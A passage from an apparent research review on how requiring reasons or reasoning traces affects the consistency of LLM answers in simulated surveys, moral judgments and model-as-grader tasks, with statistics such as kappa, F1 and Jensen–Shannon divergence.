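Another possible cause is that some models took stronger positions when they reasoned. The average absolute value of the answers, counting refusals as 0, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 in GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.54 in Qwen 2.5. A model that often gives neutral answers will answer similarly in every run, and its answers become less similar when it takes stronger positions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.3 70B and Granite 3.2 gave milder answers when they gave reasons, and their reliability still fell.

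The same survey measured how consistent a model's answers were across different items on the same topic, after averaging over the five runs. This consistency rose in six models and fell in four. In Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.36 to 0.45, even though individual answers became less repeatable. The increase may only reflect the model's milder answers, since models with weaker opinions generally scored higher on this measure.

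### Moral judgments that hardly changed

Different reasons don't necessarily lead to different answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B) on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning either off or at a low setting. Gemini's reasoning can't be fully turned off, so its lowest setting served as the comparison. The prompt asked for a verdict, then the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarianism, and then two or three sentences of reasoning. The written justification therefore followed the verdict in both conditions, and turning reasoning on added a reasoning trace before the verdict.

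Each model judged every scenario three times per setting. The yes-or-no verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. This is very stable, since a model that gave its preferred verdict 90% of the time would vary on about 27. The framework label varied on 4 to 22 scenarios. In all five models, switching reasoning on also changed the most common framework more often than the most common verdict. Claude's verdict changed on 1% of scenarios and its framework on 9%, while DeepSeek's changed on 8% and 19%.

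These models often described their reasons differently but still reached the same verdict. Tosato and colleagues' explanation holds only if the different justifications also favour different answers, which is more likely when a model has five options and no strong preference.

Madur reports the variation between repeated verdicts only as a single range covering the settings with and without reasoning, so it is unclear whether reasoning raised or lowered it. Reasoning also had little room to improve agreement, partly because Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen ran at temperature 0. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer in Claude to 2,639 in Qwen.

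One result does suggest that reasoning makes answers more consistent. Madur included ten scenarios in three versions each, which differed only in details such as a person's nationality or religion. With reasoning on, the number of scenarios in which the verdict depended on these details fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5, and it did not rise for any model. These drops are only one or two scenarios out of ten.

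### Models as graders

Stronger evidence that reasons can make answers more consistent comes from experiments on models that judge other models' writing. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 650 questions with six candidate answers each. They had a model compare every pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. The answers in the easy set came from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and were much closer in quality.

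The standard prompt asked for a detailed explanation and then a verdict. With this prompt, the share of conflicting pairs ranged across models from 7% to 28% in the easy set and from 25% to 57% in the hard set. When the researchers asked for the verdict alone, most models became less consistent in both sets. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B's consistency fell by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong models stayed about the same or improved.

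Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 120B at three levels of reasoning effort and found that its judgments became more consistent as effort increased, though they call the gain minor. Tosato and colleagues found the opposite for the same model on personality items.

In another test, the model wrote a set of grading criteria for each question, then used them to judge every pair of answers to that question. Conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%, which suggests that some of the inconsistency came from applying different criteria to different pairs. However, the model wrote only one set of criteria per question, so the result does not show that it would reach the same verdicts with a new set.

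Having several copies of a model debate the answers before giving a verdict did not always make judgments more consistent. With debate, Qwen3-4B's share of conflicting pairs rose from 13% to 33% in the easy set and from 39% to 65% in the hard set. Qwen3-30B's judgments became less consistent in the easy set and more consistent in the hard one.

These figures come from runs in which the two answers always swapped places, so they do not measure repeat agreement. A grader that always chose the first answer would have perfect repeat agreement but contradict itself on every reversed pair. Suppose writing an explanation makes this grader choose one particular text in 80% of runs, regardless of position. Conflicts under reversal would fall from 100% to 32%, but repeat agreement would also fall, from 100% to 68%. An explanation can therefore both reduce position bias and add random variation. Feng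 and colleagues' results do not show how much of the improvement came from each.

*Rating Roulette* (2025) measured agreement between repeated runs of graders. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Krippendorff's alpha over three runs was 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.265 for Llama 3.1. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and the result also depended on what they graded. When rating summaries, R1 and Qwen 3 were highly consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency, the one criterion on which Llama did best.

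### Why the results differ

The two experiments with GPT-OSS 120B provide the closest comparison, because the model was the same.

| | Tosato and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate a statement about oneself from 1 to 5 | Choose the better of two texts |
| What changed between answers | The order of 71 items, plus sampling | The order of two texts, plus sampling |
| Earlier answers in the prompt | Yes | No |
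| Temperature | 0.6 | The model's default |
| Effect of more reasoning | Less consistent answers | More consistent answers |

The difference in task probably matters. A grader's explanation can point to an error or omission that appears in the prompt on every run, so different runs have a good chance of giving the same reason. A statement such as "Is talkative" gives a model much less to examine, and the model can easily think of arguments for both agreeing and disagreeing. The grading study's results fit this account. Explanations generally helped when the texts differed clearly in quality, but their effect varied much more between models when the texts were similar.

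The effect also depends on how consistent a model is to begin with. Weaker graders had many conflicting verdicts that an explanation could fix, whereas the models in the IBM survey already had reliability scores of 0.89 to 0.99 without giving a reason. But low initial consistency doesn't guarantee an improvement. In PERSIST, small models were the least consistent without reasoning, and reasoning did not generally make them more consistent.

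Conversation history may partly explain the PERSIST result, but it can't explain the drop in the IBM survey if each item had its own prompt. Reliability on questionnaires fell with both hidden reasoning traces and written reasons, while grading became more consistent with both, so the type of reasoning doesn't distinguish the positive results from the negative ones.

### Do models lack the architecture for consistency?

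Based on their results, Tosato and colleagues suggest more broadly that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. They argue that training on text by many people leads a model to simulate many personalities at once, which may prevent it from having a stable one.

Their experiments show that instability is common, but not that the architecture causes it, because they did not compare the models with systems built on a different principle. Among the models tested, variation also depended on factors other than the basic design. Larger models were more consistent, and those with at least 50 billion parameters became steadier when the conversation history was included. Telling models to answer as a Buddhist monk also reduced variation.

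Some newer models answer very consistently when the prompt stays the same, but consistency can vary with the model and the question. In their simulation of survey respondents, Huang and Lee asked a second question alongside the one on vaccines. Over ten runs, Krippendorff's alpha for this question was 0.976 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.984 for Gemini 3 Flash, close to both models' results on vaccines. GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent, at 0.77, though this was well above its 0.60 on vaccines.

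Huang and Lee used a low temperature and an unchanged prompt, while Tosato and colleagues asked whether answers stay the same when the surrounding conversation changes. A model could repeat its answers under Huang and Lee's conditions and still change them when the conversation changes.

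## Required reasons under changed formats and reply order

Requiring a reason can make a model's answers vary more between runs of the same prompt while making them depend less on the question's layout. Some experiments relabel or reorder the options to test whether answers do depend less on layout. Others move the reason from before the choice to after it, which helps to separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of being asked for one.

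### Four layouts of the same question

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 32 million simulated answers. Each prompt described a real survey respondent and asked the model to act as a political scientist and predict that person's answer. Unlike the models in the IBM survey, these models therefore gave reasons for someone else's answer rather than their own.

| Survey | Respondents | Questions | Options |
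|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Study 2016 | 4,270 | Vote choice | 3 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study 2017 | 1,976 | Vote choice | 9 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study 2025 | 6,771 | Vote choice | 10 |
| American Trends Panel 2021 | 500 | Seven on social and cultural change | 5, in order |

The researchers tested ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. This total counts Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B twice, once with their reasoning mode off and once with it on. The researchers ran every model both with greedy decoding and at its default temperature.

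The table gives Fleiss's kappa for eight ways of obtaining an answer. Kappa is calculated across the four layouts of each question (full text or index labels, in original or reversed order) and averaged over the surveys.

| Method | What the researchers use as the answer | 1–3B | 7–8B | 32–70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Probabilities of the reply's first token | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
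| First-token restricted | The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | The same, after the fixed words "My answer is" | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | One valid option | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | One valid option, after a free-text reason | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | A probability that the model writes for each option | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
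| Open-ended classification | A free reply, which the same model then assigns to an option | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | A free reply, which the same model then turns into probabilities | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Restricted choice is the direct-choice format, and restricted reasoning adds a free-text field for a reason. Kappa was lower when a reason was required in all three size groups, but only by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05. For scale, if two layouts would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.74 would mean that they agreed for 84% of respondents, and a kappa of 0.69 that they agreed for 81%.

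Some of this small loss may come from the reasons rather than the layout, because the model wrote a new reason for each layout and different reasons could lead to different answers. But the model also wrote new text for each layout in open-ended classification, which had the highest kappa for the two larger size groups. For the largest models, the gap between the two methods that pick an option after free text (0.69 and 0.76) was wider than the gap between restricted choice and restricted reasoning. How researchers collect the text and turn it into an answer seems to matter at least as much as whether the model writes any.

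Reasoning mode had the opposite effect to the reason field. Ahnert and colleagues rescaled kappa to units of one standard deviation so that they could pool the surveys, then used a regression to estimate the effect of each method and model. Reasoning mode raised agreement across layouts by 0.26 standard deviations for Qwen 3 8B and by 0.15 for Qwen 3 32B, while the reason field lowered it by 0.08. The comparison of reasoning modes is less reliable because the regression left out settings with more than 10% invalid replies. Reasoning models gave many invalid replies with the methods based on token probabilities, so the figures for the two modes may come from different mixes of settings.

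Even so, the result contrasts with that of Tosato and colleagues, who found that reasoning made Qwen 3 models less consistent on personality items. The task may again explain the difference, since a prompt that describes a conservative Republican from Texas gives every reasoning trace the same facts to work from.

When models answer without giving reasons, their answers can change with the question's format, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions with four ordered options. They reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". Separately, they asked for an option's full text instead of its number. The temperature was 0, and the models gave no reasons. Every model's answers changed significantly.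 On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reversing the scale could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

Reversing the scale in this way gives each option both a new position and a new number. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, looked at labels more closely. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models on 1,235 opinion questions, each with five rewordings of its answer scale and six orders of its options. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half. When the researchers shuffled the options, the instruction-tuned models were more consistent if the options had no labels, apparently because they no longer had to match each symbol to a new option.

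Removing labels takes less compute than asking for reasons and makes answers more stable, but those answers may still be unrelated to the question, as they were in Song and colleagues' blank-statement test.

### Reasons and the match with survey respondents

Ahnert and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with the respondents' real answers. Their main measure for individuals is the macro-averaged F1 score. For each option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that option that were right with the share of people who chose it that the model identified correctly. The macro average gives every option equal weight, so a model can't score well by always predicting the largest party.

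For groups such as women or residents of one state, the researchers measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers. For the three election surveys, they used the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. For the American Trends Panel, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move.

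The table shows how three methods differed from the baseline, first-token probabilities. Higher F1 and lower distance are better.

| Survey | F1, direct choice | F1, reason-first | F1, verbalised distribution | Distance, direct choice | Distance, reason-first | Distance, verbalised distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US election 2016 | +0.148 | +0.138 | +0.118 | +0.045 | +0.061 | −0.028 |
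| German election 2017 | +0.242 | +0.219 | +0.233 | −0.165 | −0.197 | −0.219 |
| German election 2025 | +0.218 | +0.196 | +0.216 | −0.287 | −0.312 | −0.296 |
| American Trends Panel 2021 | +0.015 | +0.052 | +0.011 | +0.012 | −0.010 | −0.016 |

Direct choice had a higher F1 than reason-first in the three election surveys, by 0.010 to 0.023, but a lower F1 in the American Trends Panel, by 0.037. Scores in that panel were low either way. For example, the regression implies an F1 of about 0.12 for direct choice and 0.16 for reason-first for Llama 3.1 8B with full-text options.

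The results differ slightly for plain accuracy, the share of respondents whose answer the model predicted correctly. Reason-first was more accurate than direct choice in the American Trends Panel (+0.030 against +0.006) and narrowly so in the 2016 US election (+0.110 against +0.102). Direct choice was more accurate in the German surveys, by about 1 point in 2017 and 6 points in 2025. The significance tests for all these figures compare each method with first-token probabilities, so they don't show whether the reason field made a reliable difference.

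The American Trends Panel may differ because its questions are harder to answer from the description alone. The descriptions for the 2016 US election included party identification and political ideology, so giving a reason adds little to a prediction of the vote. The panel's questions on social change require more inference. But the panel is also the only survey here with an ordered scale, and four surveys are too few to separate the two explanations.

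For groups, reason-first came closer to the real distribution than direct choice did in three of the four surveys. Newly written reasons may help by adding variation. If similar simulated respondents get different reasons, their answers spread out more, and real people with similar descriptions also answer differently. Ahnert and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The verbalised distribution produces a spread of answers without relying on chance, because the model writes a probability for every option in a single reply. It had the smallest distance of all eight methods in three of the four surveys, all except the 2025 German election. Its kappa across layouts was the lowest of the three restricted methods, at 0.60 for the largest models. The researchers compared individual answers by taking the option with the highest probability, so a change from 45–42 to 42–45 counts as a different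 answer even though the distribution has hardly changed.

Reasoning mode did not consistently improve the match. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 32B had a lower F1 in all three election surveys but a higher one in the American Trends Panel (0.091 above Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.055 above it without reasoning). Part of the loss comes from invalid replies, which count as wrong. When the researchers excluded settings with many invalid replies and pooled the surveys, both Qwen models did slightly better with reasoning on. Ahnert and colleagues recommend trying the restricted methods first, since free replies and reasoning traces take far more computing time.

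### Before or after the choice

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compared all three reply formats directly. They had models answer a survey on affordable housing as US residents with an assigned party identity and housing situation. The proposed development was either an eighth of a mile or two miles from the resident's home. For each distance, the models answered one item on support for the project and another on voting for it in a referendum, both on a four-point scale.

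The researchers crossed three party identities, three housing situations (renting, owning with a mortgage and owning outright) and two question orders, making 18 combinations. They drew five prompt sets for each combination, 90 in total. Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 12B answered every set in the direct-choice, choice-first and reason-first formats at temperature 0.7. Each set has four items, so for each model there are 360 comparisons between direct choice and each of the two formats with reasons.

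| Model | Format | Same answer as direct choice | Less supportive | More supportive | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Choice-first | 96.4% | 1.1% | 2.5% | +0.014 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Reason-first | 79.4% | 18.3% | 2.2% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | Choice-first | 79.4% | 12.5% | 8.1% | −0.044 |
| Phi-4 14B | Reason-first | 70.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Choice-first | 98.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | −0.003 |
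| Gemma 3 12B | Reason-first | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0.0% | −0.356 |

Some answers would have changed even without a new format, because the models sampled at temperature 0.7. Cai and colleagues could have measured how many by running the direct-choice prompts twice, but they compared direct choice only with the other two formats. The choice-first results provide the best available estimate, since most of the changes in that format should come from sampling. This estimate is rough, because the request for a reason and the reasons given for earlier items can also affect an answer. Each model needs its own estimate, because Huang and Lee found in repeated runs that sampling noise differs widely between models.

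For Qwen and Gemma, this noise floor is low. Only 3.6% and 1.4% of their answers, respectively, changed in the choice-first format, compared with 20.6% and 35.3% in the reason-first format, so writing the reason first clearly affected their answers.

Phi's result is much weaker. Its answers changed in 29.7% of reason-first comparisons, which looks similar to the other models' rates, but they also changed in 20.6% of choice-first ones. This difference of 9 percentage points would be about 2.8 standard errors if all 360 comparisons were independent. But each run supplied four of the comparisons, and if those four always changed together, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

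The direction of the changes helps distinguish noise from a systematic shift. Sampling noise should move answers in both directions, as it seems to have done for Phi. All 127 of Gemma's changes were towards less support, and the mean change implies that all but one were by a single step. Most of Qwen's changes were also towards less support.

We can't tell from a systematic shift of this kind whether reasons make answers less consistent. Gemma may give the same less supportive answer every time it writes a reason first, and its repeat agreement would then be as high as before. The experiment shows that a direct-choice survey and a reason-first survey can give different results with the same model. To find out which format is more repeatable, a researcher would have to run each at least twice.

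Cai and colleagues also counted the topics in the reasons, using a list of keywords for 11 categories. Distance appeared more often in reasons written before the choice than in those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. When the reason came first, affordability also appeared 15 points less often and the neighbourhood 14 points more often in Qwen's reasons, and uncertainty appeared 27 points more often in Phi's.

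Qwen's increase in mentions of distance fits its fall in support, since its reasons shifted from a benefit of the project to its possible local drawbacks. Across the three models, however, larger increases in mentions of distance did not go with larger falls in support. Phi had the largest increase and almost no change in average support, while Gemma had the smallest increase and the largest fall in support. A keyword count also doesn't distinguish reasons that treat distance as an objection from reasons that dismiss it.

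Question order had a large effect of its own. In the main part of the study, eight models each completed about 720 simulated questionnaires, which the researchers compared with responses from 843 people. Among the people, moving the project closer reduced owners' support by 0.285 points more than renters'. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this, with 0.242, but its figure differed by 0.367 depending on whether the nearby or the distant project came first, a difference larger than the figure itself. The corresponding difference in people was 0.036, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

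The experiment on reply formats included both question orders, so it could also show whether giving reasons reduces this item-order effect. However, Cai and colleagues combined the two orders when they compared formats, so their comparison does not answer this.

### Prompts that leave the order unclear

In other experiments, asking for reasons changed models' choices, but the prompts do not make clear whether the models gave their reasons before or after choosing. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters from the technology sector into pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. They used 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Five models then rated how strongly they preferred one letter to the other, either directly or with two to three sentences of reasoning.

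The researchers also varied the model's role (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach) and the number of points on the scale (four, five or six), and had the models rate each letter separately instead of comparing two. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

| Cultural dimension | Required reasoning | Role | Scale points | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
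| Individualism or collectivism | 0.178 | 0.293* | 0.069* | 0.043 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.487* | 0.064 | 0.088* | 0.168* |
| Long- or short-term orientation | 0.770* | 0.367* | 0.067* | 0.053 |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.283* | 0.088 | 0.031 | 0.076* |
| Power distance | 0.015 | 0.106 | 0.046* | 0.025 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.298 | 0.338* | 0.043* | 0.102* |

Required reasoning had a significant effect on three of the six dimensions and produced the largest effect in the table. However, the columns are not directly comparable, because the effect size is the difference between weighted means for changes with two versions, such as reasoning, and the standard deviation of the means for changes with three.

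The size of the reasoning effects is also hard to interpret. The formula multiplies each condition's mean by that condition's share of the sample before subtracting. The paper describes most of its ratings as falling between 0 and 1. With equal groups, ratings in that range could not produce an effect above 0.5, so the figure of 0.770 must be on some other scale. The significance tests are easier to rely on because they depend only on how often a random reshuffling of the ratings would produce an equally large effect.

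A more serious problem is that the prompt's instructions put the reasoning before the rating, but its reply template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have written its reason too late to influence the rating. The experiment therefore shows that asking for reasons can change the ratings, but not whether the change came from giving reasons or only from the wording of the request, such as the mention of "key factors".

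*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) studied choices between gambles. One of its three pairs of options was 5,000 with probability 0.80 or 3,500 for certain. The gamble pays 4,000 on average, so someone maximising the expected payoff would take it, but many people would prefer the certain amount. Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. Some prompts stated the probabilities, and others showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option.

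The researchers asked 20 models to answer in three formats: only the letter of the chosen option, the letter "plus one brief sentence for explanation", or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. Presenting the options in both orders brought the total to 324 questions per model. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

Most of the conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, came closer to maximising the expected payoff when they gave a one-sentence explanation. They were often less rational with a mathematical explanation than with the short one. But both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the payoff-maximising choice. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller open models hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the conversational models, and two larger open reasoning models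 changed only when the prompt asked for a mathematical explanation.

The wording of these requests suggests that the letter should come first but does not require it, and Ge and colleagues say they did not separate explaining before a decision from explaining after it. The contrast between the two kinds of model makes sense in either order. A reasoning model works through the gamble in its trace under all three requests, so an extra sentence in the reply can change little. A conversational model may work something out only if the prompt asks for an explanation, and how much that helps depends on whether the explanation comes before the letter.

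Ge and colleagues also scored each model's consistency across the three requests. For each question, they calculated the share of runs in which the model chose a given option under each request, then took the gap between the highest and lowest shares. The score was 1 minus the average gap over all questions. Reasoning models scored much higher than conversational ones.

Sampling noise lowers this score even when explanations have no effect. If a model chose each option with probability 0.5 under every request, ten runs per request would still produce an average gap of about 0.27 and a score of about 0.73. A model that always made the same choice would score 1. Reasoning models were generally more decisive, so some of their lead in consistency may come from less noise rather than less sensitivity to the request. Noise is less likely to explain why short explanations moved most conversational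 models in the same direction.

### Reasons for a preference the model may not have

Requiring a model to give both a choice and a reason assumes that it has a preference to explain. Khan and colleagues showed that conclusions can depend heavily on this assumption. Mazeika and colleagues had concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and a person from another. They tested every pair of 11 countries in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1.

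On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the average ratings ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask for them, and that the ranking is weak evidence of a bias in the model.

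Position bias probably didn't cause the ranking, because every pair appeared in both orders. GPT-4o may slightly favour some countries, with this tendency deciding its answer only when the scale has no midpoint. Its training may also have taught it to say that all lives are equal, whatever tendencies it has. The uniform answers on the five-point scale are consistent with both possibilities, and also with GPT-4o having no preference.

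This matters for tests of required reasons because the five-point version produced perfect agreement between runs without asking for reasons. Had the four-point version asked for them, GPT-4o would have had to argue for saving one nationality over another. If it had given the same argument each time, its answers would have become more consistent and the ranking would have looked more like a settled preference. Offering a neutral option in both the direct-choice and reason-first conditions would show how often the model has a preference to justify.

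## Whether justified answers come closer to human answers

A model can become more consistent while representing a group of people less accurately. In the earlier example of 100 people with the same profile, 60 support a policy and 40 oppose it. A model that always answers "support" matches the most individuals but hides the disagreement. The table compares three invented models that answer for this group.

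| Runs in which the model answers "support" | Repeat agreement | People matched, out of 100 | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 52 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 58 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 60 | 0.24 |

The last column measures how far the model's distribution of answers, Q, is from the human one, P:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where H is entropy with base-2 logarithms. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common. If the model always gives the majority answer, the average of the two distributions is 80–20, with an entropy of 0.72. The human distribution has an entropy of 0.97 and the model's has none, so the divergence is 0.72 − 0.97/2, or about 0.24. The model's answers would look the same for a group that split 90–10.

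On an ordered scale, a model can match the average of human answers without matching their spread. If half of a group answers 2 and the other half answers 4, a model that always answers 3 has the correct mean, but its answers show none of the group's disagreement and never match the answer any person gave.

Requiring a reason could move a model in either direction, depending on how much its arguments vary between runs.

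### A noodle survey with three levels of reasoning

In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made simulated answers less like human ones. They used ten models to reproduce a 2010 experiment in which 52 South Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for instant noodles. The participants saw 12 promotions, combining three brands with four kinds of offer, such as a coupon or a free gift. For each promotion, they said whether they would buy noodles, which brand and how many packs. The data had never been public, so they were probably not in the models' training data.

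Each model answered five times for every participant and promotion. In the no-reasoning condition, it gave only its answers. In the free condition, it first listed plausible background assumptions about the participant. In the structured condition, it separated general assumptions about noodle shopping from specific ones about the participant. The researchers then added these assumptions to the prompt.

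| Condition | Correlation with human pattern | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.759 | 0.264 |
| Free notes | 0.722 | 0.286 |
| Structured notes | 0.692 | 0.290 |

The correlation measures whether the models' answers rose and fell across the promotions as people's did. Both measures worsened as the reasoning became more structured. Moon and colleagues suggest that a written reasoning trace commits the model to one justification, which narrows the range of answers it might give.

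Their experiment does not test this explanation directly. The instructions prohibited any conclusion about brand or quantity, so the notes did not justify an answer. The model wrote one note per participant in each run, and the researchers reused it for all 12 promotions. This is more like giving one reason for a whole questionnaire than giving a reason for each item.

Divergence can also rise without the distribution narrowing. If people split 60–40 and a model splits 40–60, the two distributions have the same spread, but the divergence between them is 0.029, slightly more than the 0.026 difference between no reasoning and structured notes. The fall in correlation suggests that reasoning changed how the models responded to the promotions, since narrowing alone would not necessarily lower the correlation. Moon and colleagues did not report the variance of the answers in each reasoning condition.

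The effects are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for them. In the 60–40 example, the divergence would rise by about 0.026 if the model's share of majority answers went from 85% to 89%. In Moon and colleagues' own figures, the format of the participant description had a larger effect than reasoning, although they call reasoning the largest of the three prompt effects they tested. Describing the participant as structured data instead of prose raised the correlation by 0.080 and lowered the divergence by 0.046, while structured notes lowered the correlation by 0.067 and raised the divergence by 0.026.

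The correlations are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Moon and colleagues describe them as averages over all models and all three kinds of answer, but the separate results average about 0.74 for brand choice, 0.30 for quantity and zero for the decision to buy, or roughly 0.35 overall. If they pooled the three kinds of answer before calculating the correlation, part of it would arise only because pack counts are larger numbers than purchase rates.

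The experiment covered 52 young adults, one product and 12 promotions, so the result is a reason to test other surveys rather than a general finding about reasoning. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a model can predict the average well but the distribution poorly. Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error in the mean number of packs, at 0.73, but the Wasserstein distance between its distribution and the human one was 1.81 packs. Using the participants' overall distribution for every promotion gave a distance of 0.64, which was better than any of the ten models.

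### Better ranking without better accuracy

Reasoning had a more favourable effect in a larger experiment with much more detailed profiles. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Each twin simulated one person based on that person's earlier answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann asked three open-weight models to predict the members' answers to 183 questions that were not in the profiles.

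The researchers tested each model with five amounts of information, from basic demographics to more than 700 earlier answers, presented either as a prose summary or as a question-and-answer dialogue. They ran all ten set-ups with and without a reasoning trace before the answer, and collected over 2.1 million answers in total.

Two measures compare the twins' answers with the human answers. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, so a 3 in place of a 4 on a five-point scale scores 0.75. The correlation, calculated for each question with ordered or numerical answers, measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. For each model, the table shows the average effect of reasoning over the ten set-ups.

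| Model | Mean change in correlation | Set-ups with a higher correlation | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | +0.072 | 10 of 10 | −0.008 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.036 | 9 of 10 | −0.002 |
| Ministral 3 14B | −0.015 | 4 of 10 | +0.016 |

Reasoning therefore helped two of the models tell people apart, without bringing their answers closer to the right ones on average. Correlation and accuracy can diverge because a model can score fairly well on accuracy by giving answers near the middle for everyone. When Kinzinger and Hartmann removed the profile from Qwen's prompt, its accuracy was still 0.65 to 0.66, although it could no longer distinguish between people and its correlation was zero. Gemma had the highest accuracy in the study, 0.788, and Qwen had the highest correlation, 0.590, both with reasoning and the full dialogue.

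The Gemma comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers used the same model in both conditions and changed only the instruction to reason. For Qwen and Ministral, they compared separately trained reasoning and non-reasoning versions, so some of the difference could come from the training rather than from the reasoning traces.

Correlation can rise without the spread of answers improving. Digital twins whose answers run only from 2.8 to 3.2 can rank people perfectly even if those people's real answers run from 1 to 5. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, an earlier evaluation by Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes.

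The survey company Verasight, however, found no reliable improvement in accuracy when it moved to GPT-5 with chain-of-thought reasoning and added voter turnout and a question about attitudes to each profile. *Synthetic Sampling Report II* (Morris, Leff and Enns) compared the simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 American adults, and one estimate of immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 percentage points. Because the company changed the model, the reasoning and the profiles at once, the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

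Evidence on whole distributions is mixed too. Ahnert and colleagues found that when models gave a reason first, their answers came closer to those of real groups in three of four surveys. In Libovický's comparison with American averages, justifications brought answers closer when the model sampled them but moved them further away under greedy decoding. Both studies asked for a reason with each answer, so they are closer to the practice reviewed here than Moon and colleagues' study is.

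### When agreement rises and the distribution gets worse

A researcher who checks only individual-level agreement could choose a prompt that makes the simulated population less realistic. The vaccine study by Huang and Lee contains an example, although it did not test the effect of asking for reasons. Its six prompts varied where party identification appeared in the profile and whether the prompt was written casually or like a formal survey record.

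Besides the question on vaccine safety, the three models predicted how much confidence each of the 340 respondents had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, on a three-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D/E.

Kappa is 1 − D/E, where D is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the respondents' real answers, and E is the mean squared difference expected after shuffling the predictions among the respondents. E equals the variance of the predictions plus the variance of the real answers plus the squared difference between their means. Kappa can therefore rise because the predictions become more accurate, which lowers D, or because they become more spread out, which raises E. If D goes from 0.60 to 0.62 and E from 0.90 to 1.00, kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.38 even though the errors have grown.

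Averaged over the positions of party identification, the formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa on the oversight question by 0.046, but they also raised its mean squared error by 0.017 and moved its distribution further from the real one. The formal style did not have this drawback in the other two models. Across the whole study, kappa was higher in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, and in eight of those 23 the squared error was also higher.

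Other changes more clearly improved the match to individuals' answers. Moving party identification to the front of the profile raised kappa on the same question by 0.161 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.122 for Claude, and reduced their average errors. Requiring a reason might act like either kind of change, by drawing the model's attention to useful information about the person or by leading it to exaggerate what that information implies.

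### Profiles that explain too much

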